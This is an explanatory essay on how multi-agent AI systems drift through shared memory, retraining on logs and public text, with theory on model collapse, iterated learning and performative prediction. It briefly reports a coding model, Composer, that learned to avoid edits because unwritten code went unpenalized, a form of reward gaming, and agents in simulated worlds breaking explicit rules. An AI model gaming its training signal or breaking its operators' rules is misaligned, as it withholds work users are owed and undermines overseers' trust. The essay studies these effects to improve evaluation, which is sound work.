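# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems with feedback loops: how agents that learn from their own interactions can drift

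## How agents' outputs feed back into agents, and what one-off tests miss

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work in a shared setting and exchange text. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a web browser or a command line, usually with standing instructions and a memory. Companies use such groups to write software and handle customer requests. Researchers also build agent societies, groups whose members interact repeatedly and can affect one another's later behaviour, to study how opinions and rules spread. In both cases, agents read or learn from what other agents write. Because of this feedback loop, a group may behave differently next month than it did when its developers tested it.

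Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. They add that good behaviour in the parts need not produce good behaviour in the whole. These claims are about what can happen. Determining how often it happens, and how much of it comes from the feedback loop, requires measurement.

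### Four channels from one agent to another

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers inside it, by showing the model large amounts of text or scoring its attempts at tasks. Developers then usually leave the weights fixed. After that, the model's output depends on the weights, the context and some randomness in the choice of words. The context is the text the model receives, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. The model keeps nothing between calls. If an agent appears to remember last week, the software around it saved some text (its memory) and put part of that text back into the context.

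One agent can affect another's behaviour only by changing the other's context or weights. In practice, there are four channels, two that change context and two that change weights.

In a shared conversation, one agent's message goes into another's context. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a commercial version in which a lead agent splits a job among specialist agents, which work in parallel on shared files and feed their results into the lead agent's context. A message affects the agent that receives it at the next turn, often within seconds. Starting a new conversation removes the effect completely, unless an agent saved something along the way.

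Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes persistent memories stored as files that several agents can share, so a note from one agent may appear in another's context days later. Anthropic has since added a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, extracts patterns across agents and reorganises the memory. Developers can approve its changes first or let them apply automatically. The agents' behaviour therefore changes from session to session while their weights stay fixed. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same models with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories. The biased memories consistently degraded the models' tool use, while the neutral ones had little effect.

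Starting a new conversation does not undo this, because the memory carries over. Anthropic's system keeps an audit log and lets developers restore an earlier version of a memory file, which helps if they know which version was sound. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when an operator resets the wrong part. The agent's self-description originally stressed caution. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed decisiveness, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the cautious text but left the memories in place. An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' behaviour, rated how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift survived. The experiment was very small, with five test tasks and one model family. It is also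 unsurprising that the agent kept favouring speed, since its memories recorded that preference. Still, checking only the self-description would have wrongly suggested that the agent was back to normal.

Retraining on logged interactions changes the weights themselves. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, retrains its model Composer. Cursor collects users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor tested every new version before release, but it caught the problem by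 monitoring the model in use. Clearing the context or the memory doesn't undo a change to the weights, so the operator has to restore an older copy of them or train again.

Users are part of Cursor's loop, and their complaints help counteract the model's bad behavior. Without such an outside signal, theorists expect model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data make more errors or produce less varied outputs.

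The slowest channel is public text. Developers train later models on web pages that increasingly contain the output of earlier ones. Anthropic documented a clear case in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4. About 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on fictional misaligned AI had entered the model's pretraining, the broad first stage of training, without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model then sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company from the scenario, as if the company had really been involved in its training. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had influenced the model's behaviour more broadly. Further training removed most of the effect, but the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.6 still has a section on "continued hallucinations" about the same scenario.

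This channel works over months, from one generation of models to the next, and no operator of a single system can reset it. Developers can filter their data, and Anthropic now adds machine-readable markers to its published transcripts to make that easier. (An agent with web access can read public text the same day, of course. The text then works like a shared file.)

### What counts as drift

Drift is a change over time in the behaviour of an agent or a society, relative to a stated baseline. Baselines differ between papers. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines semantic drift as the distance between an agent's current memory and an unaltered record of what happened, and goal drift as departure from the original instructions. An agent with a garbled memory may still follow its instructions well. Tallam compares the agent with its own earlier state by measuring how far each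 part that can change has moved between two points in time, weighting each distance by how much that part matters for safety, and adding up the results. The weights are a matter of judgement, and evaluators could reasonably disagree about them.

With a group, it matters whether the drift is in a single agent, in the group's average or in the variety within the group. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, give each agent a position xᵢ from −1 (strongly against a proposal) to +1 (strongly for it). If x̄ is the average of N agents, the variety is the variance:

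σ² = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Two agents at −0.5 and +0.5 have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If they swap places, each has drifted by 1, but the average and variance don't change. If they meet at 0, the average stays the same but the variance falls to 0. If each moves up by 0.4, the average rises by 0.4 and the variance doesn't change. A study that reports only one of these measures can miss the other kinds of drift.

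Fadel and colleagues ran groups of 25 agents for ten rounds of discussion on contested topics, using small open models. They paired each group with a control in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The groups ended less varied than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, but the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. The drift therefore looks much larger when the groups are compared with their first round than when they are compared with the control. Only the difference between the groups and the control comes from conversation.

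Drift is not bad in itself. Anthropic reports that the online retailer Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that learn from every session. Agents may also settle on one of two equally good file formats, which is a harmless convention. It becomes a norm once the agents expect it of one another and uphold it, for example by sanctions. Agreement is useful when agents converge on the right answer to a sum, but harmful when their operator was relying on them as independent checks.

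The way an agent is scored can also change. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, a change in the mix of reviewers who scored the agent hid a real improvement. The agent's performance also changed at times when the developers had recorded no new release.

### Why one test of one model is not enough

A one-off evaluation starts a fresh agent on a task, scores the result and discards the agent's state. A longitudinal evaluation keeps the same agent or society running and measures it at intervals. Most agent benchmarks are one-off. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) points out that they reset the agent between tasks, so they measure its current performance but cannot measure how it changes. Resetting makes sense for comparing models fairly, but it prevents an agent's outputs from feeding back through its memory. Testing an agent alone also prevents feedback through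 conversation with its peers.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark that leaves memory switched on. They treat the agent as a model plus the software that writes, stores and retrieves its memory, and write the process as

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ)

where Mₜ is the memory at session t, Hₜ is that session's dialogue, and U is the procedure, with settings θ, that turns both into the next memory. The runs last 50 to 200 sessions. At set points the agent answers questions from its memory without altering it, so that the test does not itself cause drift. Accuracy fell overall as sessions accumulated, at a rate that varied with the memory system, though nobody had retrained the models.

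That benchmark follows single agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing whole populations over long periods. It compares ordinary evaluations to exams, and argues that small biases in tool use or risk tolerance can compound through an agent's context, memory and peers. In its simulated worlds, agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast broke explicit rules in 4.6% of actions when surrounded by copies of the same model, and in 0.4% when mixed with other models. A test of the model only among its own copies would therefore have been too pessimistic about its behaviour in the mixed group. The figures come from one representative run per world, so they illustrate the possibility but don't establish the size of the effect. *Emergence World* treats short tests of single agents as necessary but insufficient. This seems right, because a model that fails such a test is unlikely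 to be worth running for a month.

Test results also go out of date. By the next day, a result for Composer could apply to a version several releases old. Public text can make a test unreliable too. The published transcripts had entered Claude Opus 4's training data, so Anthropic could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment.

### A worked example: copying with a slight bias

Suppose eleven agents handle refund requests. Each has a leniency score between 0 (refuse everything) and 100 (grant everything). The scores start at 40, 42, 44 and so on up to 60, an average of 50. In every round, each agent changes its score to the average of the other ten scores plus half a point.

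A tester shows one agent ten peers whose scores average 50, and the agent answers 50.5. If the tester allows an error of two points, the agent passes. The tester can repeat this a thousand times with a fresh agent and get 50.5 every time.

Now let the agents run together. For an agent at position x in a group with average m, the other ten average m + (m − x)/10, so its next position is

m + (m − x)/10 + 0.5

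Each round, an agent's distance from the group average therefore shrinks to a tenth of what it was, and the average rises by 0.5. After one round the average is 50.5, which looks harmless, but the variance has already dropped from 40 to 0.4. After fifty rounds all eleven agents are at 75, far more lenient than any of them was at the start.

Copying alone could not have caused this. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) explains that if each new position is an average of existing ones, no agent can leave the range in which the group began, which was 40 to 60 in this example. The half-point bias moves the agents, and copying makes it accumulate because each round's biased output is the next round's starting point.

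Real agents need not follow this rule. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted several rules to discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control. One of the better ones was

z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ₀ z(0) + λ_b b

Here z(t) lists the agents' opinions at time t, W is how much each agent weighs its own and its peers' current views, z(0) is the starting opinions, and b is the opinion the model tends towards on that topic. The three λ weights sum to one. Adding the b term cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

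The difference from the refund example is that b is a fixed point. The agents feel a pull that weakens as they approach it, where the refund agents get the same push for ever. If the pull is 2% of the remaining distance to 75, the first step from 50 is again exactly half a point:

| Round | Fresh agent, reset each time | Group average, constant push of 0.5 | Group average, 2% pull towards 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
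| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| 200 | 50.5 | 100 (end of scale) | 74.6 |

One group levels off while the other continues to the end of the scale, but a one-round test can't distinguish them, and even a ten-round test could barely do so.

How much agents copy their peers varies. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed a peer-averaging rule almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents fitted it worst. Probine and colleagues found much weaker peer influence: an agent's own previous opinion carried a weight of 0.60 to 0.70, and its neighbours' opinions between 0.004 and 0.17. Llama 3.1 agents nearly ignored their neighbours. When agents do this, most of their drift would occur without other agents, so attributing it to the group would be a mistake.

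The assumption that agents do not hold on to their starting opinions has better support. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found that, in the models that changed their opinions, the next opinion depended mostly on the latest one, and the initial opinion had almost no weight. Probine and colleagues also put the weight on the starting opinion at 0.04 or less. When the starting opinion has so little influence, small shifts can add up.

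Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the refund example with real models in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They stored each agent's belief as a number between 0 and 1, used a model to put it into words and a model to convert the words back into a number, then updated the listeners' beliefs by a fixed rule. Individual messages were conveyed well, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between what speakers believed and what listeners heard. They then had 20 easily persuaded agents, with an average belief of 0.50, discuss an invented policy question for 20 rounds. The group converged on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because the small misreadings were all in the same direction. With GPT-5.4, the misreadings largely cancelled out and the group finished at its starting average of 0.50.

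## What theory predicts for models trained on one another's output

The agents in the refund example changed only a score, but when developers train a model on model-written text, errors enter its weights and the next model learns from them. Theorists study this process with models simple enough to solve exactly, such as a bell curve or a straight line. The simplest case has only one model.

### One model that learns from its own samples

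Suppose a model generates numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². In each generation, a trainer draws n numbers from the current model, discards all older data and fits a new normal distribution to the sample. The standard fit uses the sample average x̄ as the new mean and (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² as the new variance.

On average, the new variance comes out slightly too small. The spread around the true mean splits into two parts:

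Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the average of n numbers has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives

E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

With n = 100, the model's expected variance falls by 1% per generation. About 37% remains after 100 generations (0.99 to the power of 100), and less than 1% remains after 500.

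The mean also drifts, because each sample average differs slightly from the previous mean and these errors add up. After 100 generations, the expected squared distance from the original mean is 63% of the original variance, which equals the variance the curve has lost. In the long run, the model's distribution narrows to a spike at a random location.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance keeps the expected variance constant, but Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, proved that the expected standard deviation still shrinks exponentially. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. With n = 100, their approximation gives an expected standard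 deviation of about 78% of its initial value after 100 generations. The average variance stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few runs.

Text consists of categories rather than numbers, but the logic is similar. Suppose a phrase appears in one text out of a thousand. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not including it, and a model that only copies the frequencies in its sample can then never produce it again. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the stages that Shumailov and colleagues, who formalised the term "model collapse", found in experiments. At first rare patterns fade while average performance looks stable, so a test of average performance would miss this stage. Later the whole output narrows and becomes less accurate.

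### Replacing old data or adding to them

The trainer in this example discards the old data each time. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the trainer keeps them. They studied linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between some inputs and an output. Each new model learns from outputs that earlier models generated, with fresh noise added. If d is the number of inputs, T the number of data points per generation and σ² the variance of the noise, the expected test error in generation g is

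replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × g

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The first grows without limit, while the sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

This might seem to be an effect of having more data. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The terms in the sum are then 1/i instead of 1/i², and the error grows slowly but without limit. As multiples of the first generation's error:

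| Generation | Latest data only | Growing dataset, all from the latest model | All data kept, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

The same contrast appeared in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Replacing the data raised the test error in every configuration, and after ten generations one model wrote, "She said goodbye her mom and said goodbye." Accumulating data kept the error steady or lowered it. Keeping the original stories in the training data protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories. The protection was weaker for a model that generated faces. Its error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

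Both cases occur in practice. Old web pages mostly stay online, and training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. An operator who retrains agents only on last week's logs is much closer to the replacement case.

Whether a model has "collapsed" also depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, but they list three other uses of the word: output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a later count of eight definitions. The bell curve fits some of these definitions but not others. The expected squared error of its mean never exceeds the original variance, so by that measure its error does not grow without limit, but it ends up producing practically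 the same number every time.

### Several models: who learns from whom

With several models, the outcome depends on which models train on which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these relationships as a directed graph. Each node is a model, and an edge from A to B means that B trains on A's output. A model that trains on its own output has a self-loop. A natural data source is a node with no incoming edges, and its output follows the true distribution that all the models are meant to learn.

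All models start by training on real data. In each round, every model generates data and sends them along its outgoing edges. The receiving models then retrain only on the data they receive, so real data affect retraining only if they arrive through an edge. A model without incoming edges never changes after its initial training. Wu and colleagues treat it as a stable source, like natural data, even though that training left it with some error.

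Let r(t) be a model's expected error after t rounds, and r\*(t) the error that the same training procedure would give with the same number of real samples. The model collapses if

lim sup r(t)/r\*(t) = ∞ as t → ∞

In other words, the ratio exceeds any fixed limit if the rounds go on long enough.

To state their condition, call a learning model "cut off" if no path along the edges leads to it from any stable source. A learning model collapses if and only if it is cut off, or a path leads to it from a model that is. Their example has six models:

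| Model | Learns from | Collapses? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | no | never changes |
| 2 | nothing | no | never changes |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | no | both sources are stable |
| 4 | itself | yes | cut off |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | yes | model 4 is cut off |
| 6 | 3 | no | a path from 1 and 2, none from 4 |

Model 6 trains only on another model's output and doesn't collapse, so training on synthetic data alone isn't enough to cause collapse. Model 5 collapses even though half of its sources are stable. This is perhaps the most surprising part of the result, because in research on single models, enough real data usually prevents collapse.

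A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training adds one unit of squared error. Model 4 keeps its previous error, so it has about 50 units after 50 rounds. If model 5 takes half its data from model 4, it inherits half of model 4's deviation and therefore a quarter of its squared error, or about 12 units. If it takes a tenth of its data from model 4, it inherits a hundredth of the squared error, or half a unit. That error still grows without limit, so model 5 still collapses by the definition, but it might take hundreds of rounds for anyone to notice.

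Adding an edge from model 1 to model 4 would stabilize both, because stable data would then correct model 4's drift in every round. The framework also covers accumulated data. Each past generation becomes a fixed node, and the original data is upstream of all of them, so no model is cut off from it.

Adding a single edge can also make every model in a network collapse. In another of their examples, model 1 never updates, models 2 to 5 each learn from all the models before them, and model 3 also receives natural data. None of them collapses. But if model 1 starts learning from model 2, the two form a closed loop and all five models collapse, including model 3. Wu and colleagues simulated both graphs with 1,000 samples per edge. The error ratios stayed below 5 in the original graph, but with the extra edge the largest passed 80 within 50 rounds.

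A developer therefore can't judge the risk from its own mix of data alone. It would also need to know what data its suppliers' models were trained on, which companies rarely publish.

### Better models that become more alike

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied the case in which every model learns from all the others. Each developer has a private dataset and access to a shared public one. In every generation, all the models' outputs go into a common pool, and each developer retrains on a mixture of its original data and the pool, with the pool making up a fraction α of the mixture. In their linear theory, the errors settle at a finite level when α is below 1, given suitable data, and grow from generation to generation when α is 1.

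The pool can also help, because it carries information from one developer's private data to the others. A simple example shows both effects. Three models estimate the same quantity from private data, with independent errors of variance 1. Each then moves halfway from its own estimate to the average of the three. The error variance of each model falls from 1 to 0.5, and the variance between the models falls to a quarter of what it was. But the average of the three estimates is no more accurate than before, and the models' errors now have a correlation of 0.5, which makes the models less useful as checks on one another.

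Vu and colleagues tested this with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) two on different sets of science questions and one on school mathematics, and ran 15 generations. Without the pool, a model had a loss (prediction error) of around 3 on a task it hadn't been trained on, compared with around 2 for the model that specialised in that task. When half the data came from the pool, the weaker model's loss fell to the specialist's level. Vu and colleagues call this homogenisation, but their evidence is that the losses became similar, and two models with equal losses can still make different mistakes.

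Training on the output of a different kind of model can speed up the loss of variety. Gao and Li analysed a text model that picks hashtags and an image model that draws a picture for each one, where each retrains on the results of the other. When pictures for different hashtags look alike, credit for a picture spreads over many hashtags, and the text model loses variety slowly. As the image model narrows, its pictures identify their hashtags more clearly. The text model then loses variety faster, approaching the maximum expected rate, at which each update with N samples multiplies variety by (1 − 1/N), as for the bell curve. Pictures for rare hashtags lose variety first because they have the fewest samples. Gao and Li also proved that a steady supply of new hashtags and users' pictures keeps variety above zero.

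### Chains of learners and their prior

In the linear theory, errors accumulate but have no preferred direction. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before it, explains why a chain of learners might drift in a particular direction. Linguists developed the idea to explain how languages acquire structure as each generation learns from the last. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two decades of this work.

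The mathematical version uses Bayesian learners. Such a learner has a prior P(h), which says how plausible it finds each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it updates to the posterior

P(h|d) ∝ P(d|h) P(h)

where P(d|h) is the probability of the data if h is true. The learner then picks a hypothesis and generates data for the next learner.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) restates the central result, which Griffiths had proved with Kalish. If all learners share the same prior and the same P(d|h), and each draws its hypothesis at random from the posterior, the chain converges to the prior. To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis is already a random draw from the prior. The hypothesis and the data generated from it then follow the joint distribution P(d|h)P(h). The next learner draws a new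 hypothesis from P(h|d), which leaves this joint distribution unchanged, so the new hypothesis is also a draw from the prior. As long as the chain can reach every hypothesis, it converges to the prior from any starting point.

Suppose each agent in a chain adopts report format A or B after reading two reports by its predecessor. An agent uses its adopted format 80% of the time, and the shared prior gives A a 70% chance. If the first agent adopts B, the probability of adopting A is 34% for the second agent, 52% for the third and 61% for the fourth. After ten steps it is 70%, the same as the prior, so the first agent's choice has almost no effect by then.

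Learners may instead pick the most probable hypothesis every time. In this example, an agent that reads one report in each format will then always choose A, and only two reports in B will make it choose B. The chain settles at 90% A, well above the prior. The same happens with a prior of 51%, since even a slight preference breaks every tie. Kirby describes this pattern in a model of regular and irregular word forms: learners need some preference for regularity, but its strength makes no difference to the outcome. Learners who see less data amplify the preference more. (With ten reports instead of two, the agents would settle at 84%.)

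This matters for evaluation because a 51% preference would be very hard to detect in a single agent, even if the choice were whether to skip a safety check.

Kirby also describes an experiment showing how limited information affects people. Participants copied a drawing, and each copy went to the next person. The drawings became simpler along the chain when participants had to draw from memory, but changed without losing complexity when the original stayed in view. By analogy, agents that pass on short summaries might drift towards their preferences faster than agents that pass on full records.

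Having many possible hypotheses does not delay this much. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language evolution with n possible languages, in which learners given lessons of fixed length stop learning anything new after roughly log n × log log n rounds. Chance also affects which variants survive. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Reali and Griffiths linked chains of Bayesian learners to neutral evolution in genetics, where variants spread or die out at random even though none is better than the others. A rare phrase disappears in the same way when it happens to be missing from a sample.

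These results also apply to agents with fixed weights if their responses to a context resemble Bayesian updating. Zhu and Griffiths tested this by running 100 chains of GPT-4 for 12 steps each, without any training. In one task, the model saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and that estimate set the chance of heads for the next ten flips. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, but most ended near 0% or 100%, much as human chains do.

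An average over all the chains would have hidden this split. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) makes the same objection to collapse theory, which usually tracks an average across runs. The paper tested a store that an agent writes for itself. At one setting, the runs ended at two opposite extremes, with only 3.6% of 220 runs finishing in between.

The convergence result has strict conditions, and language models don't always meet them. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that choose at random, as the result requires, from models that choose deterministically. Agents built on different models probably don't share a prior either. Kirby notes that in most versions of the theory, the prior influences the outcome, but the outcome doesn't match it exactly. Guo and colleagues, who also tested the idea by fine-tuning language models, describe the link to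 model collapse as a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence.

### How far the results carry over to language models

Wu and colleagues proved their condition for linear regression and for M-estimators, which are models fitted by minimising an average loss over the data. The proof for linear regression holds for finite samples. It assumes that rounds are independent, that every edge supplies at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data, and that the noise variance stays within fixed limits. M-estimators include logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, and Poisson regression, which predicts counts.

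The proof for M-estimators doesn't cover large language models, although they are also trained by minimising an average loss. It assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that exactly one setting of its parameters fits best, and that training finds this setting. The second assumption is false for large neural networks, because swapping two units changes the weights but not the behaviour, so many settings fit equally well. The first and third are doubtful too.

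The proof for M-estimators also takes the sample size to infinity before accounting for the number of rounds. With 100 samples per generation, the error of the bell curve's mean levels off at 100 times the benchmark, because a curve that has shrunk to zero width adds no new noise. A model can therefore lose all its variety while its error stays a finite multiple of the benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond the proofs. Wu and colleagues ran their five-model example with neural networks that generate images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They continued training from the previous weights, as developers often do, and measured image quality with a score that the training did not optimise. Over 50 rounds, quality worsened in the graph with the extra edge but not in the other. But these models were image generators, and the language models that Gerstgrasser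 and colleagues and Vu and colleagues used had at most 350 million parameters and did not act as agents.

Real systems also select their data. The theorems assume that models pass on random samples of their output, whereas people mostly publish text they like, and Cursor's training depends on users' reactions. This selection can add outside information, but it can also push behaviour towards whatever gets selected. Agents in a society also don't all have the same target, although Wu and colleagues assume they do. A negotiator and an auditor, for example, should not converge on one distribution.

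For these reasons, the theory is a better guide to which feedback loops need watching than to how fast a language model will deteriorate. The number of training rounds also matters. If a company released a new model every six months and trained each one on web text, 50 rounds would take 25 years. At Cursor's fastest pace, they would take less than 11 days.

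## What theory says about when feedback loops settle, turn chaotic or lose safety

The models discussed so far affected later training only through the text or images they produced. Deployed agents can also change how the people and systems around them behave, which changes the data developers use to retrain them. For example, an agent that grants refunds easily may attract more requests from customers who don't qualify. Theorists call this effect of a deployed model on its own future data performative prediction.

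### When retraining one model settles

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app. If the app predicts that a side road will be fast, drivers take it and slow it down. Suppose that when the app predicts x minutes, the drive takes 45 − 0.5x minutes. The app first predicts 20 minutes, the drive takes 35, and the developers retrain the app to predict 35. If they keep retraining it after each drive, the next three drives take 27.5, 31.25 and about 29.4 minutes, getting closer to 30. When the app predicts 30, the drive takes 30, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

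If drivers respond three times as strongly, the drive takes 75 − 1.5x minutes. A prediction of 30 would still come true, but the app's predictions no longer converge to it. Starting from a prediction of 28, the drives take 33, 25.5, 36.75 and 19.9 minutes, and the error grows each time.

In general, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that follows the deployment of a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. Retraining means choosing

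θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it causes gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. The navigation app has β/γ = 1, so ρ is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

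A stable model can still perform poorly. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, and in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites constructed cases in which the stable models have the highest possible loss. An agent whose behaviour has stopped changing may therefore have settled on behaviour its operator doesn't want.

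### Several learners and the route to chaos

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) extended the framework to several learners that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the price they forecast. Each learner i has an influence λᵢ on the outcome, and the collective influence L is the sum of the λᵢ. In the model, as with the navigation app, the learners' predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction.

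A set of models is stable if, given the data that results from all of them together, no learner could reduce its loss by switching to another model. Each learner updates its model in steps whose size depends on a learning rate. Piliouras and Yu proved that the learners converge to the stable set if their learning rates are small enough given how strongly the models influence the data. Under some technical conditions, this holds for any number of input features and for learners with different learning rates.

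Their simulation has two features, and all the learners start with the same model. Each learner gives the first feature a weight p and the second a weight 1 − p. The weight then changes by the rule

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp[20η(1 + L)(pₜ − 0.7)])

The stable weight is 0.7. With L = 14 and a start at 0.2, the rule gives:

| Round | p with η = 0.05 | p with η = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
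| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Near 0.7, each round multiplies the learners' distance from that point by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With the smaller learning rate, this factor is −0.575, so the learners overshoot by less each time. With the larger one, it is −2.15, so they overshoot by more each time and move away from 0.7.

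Collective influence also grows with the number of learners. If each had an influence of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, eight learners would settle, but nine would keep overshooting. A test with eight learners would therefore wrongly suggest that nine would settle too.

Piliouras and Yu proved that, for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. Chaotic here means Li–Yorke chaos, in which there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of the resulting paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The proof covers two features and a learning rate common to all learners, and it doesn't show that most starting points behave this way. The learners are also small linear models, so the result shows that overreaction to a shared environment can cause chaos, but not that groups of language models are prone to it.

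### Who influences whom

A single number for collective influence ignores how the learners are connected. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace it with a matrix Γ, whose entry Γᵢⱼ limits how far a change in learner j's model can move learner i's best response. Retraining converges to a single stable set of models if

ρ(Γ) < 1

where ρ(Γ), the spectral radius, is the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance per round in the long run.

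Suppose a change in A's model moves B's best response three times as far, while a change in B's model moves A's best response only 0.2 times as far. A disturbance that goes round the loop returns at 0.6 of its original size, so the spectral radius ρ(Γ) is √0.6, or about 0.77, and the pair settles. If B had no effect on A, the spectral radius would be 0, however strongly A influenced B. Wu and colleagues' theorem on which models train on which also depends on loops.

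Weak influences can also add up. If each of 25 learners responds to all 24 others with a strength of only 0.05, the spectral radius is 1.2. If the learners are instead arranged in a ring and each responds only to one neighbour, with strength 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5. An earlier criterion, which combined the influences into one number, would have given 2.5 for the ring, and therefore no guarantee.

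When ρ(Γ) is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but the system may still settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed a noisy example with ρ(Γ) = 1 + ε in which the learners' expected total loss grows in proportion to time for on the order of 1/ε rounds, whatever learning rule they use. Sharing information doesn't help in this example, because even an observer who saw everything would need that long to work out the right response. When ρ(Γ) is below 1, disturbances can still grow for a while before they shrink, so a short test could make a stable system look unstable.

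The matrix is hard to measure because each entry describes how one learner would respond if another deployed a different model, and outside events may affect both at once. The theorem also assumes that the influences stay fixed, that the learners find their exact best response each round, and that their losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one minimum), which isn't true of large neural networks.

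Finding a stable model is also hard when feedback is strong. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, even with a single learner and ρ just above 1, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem.

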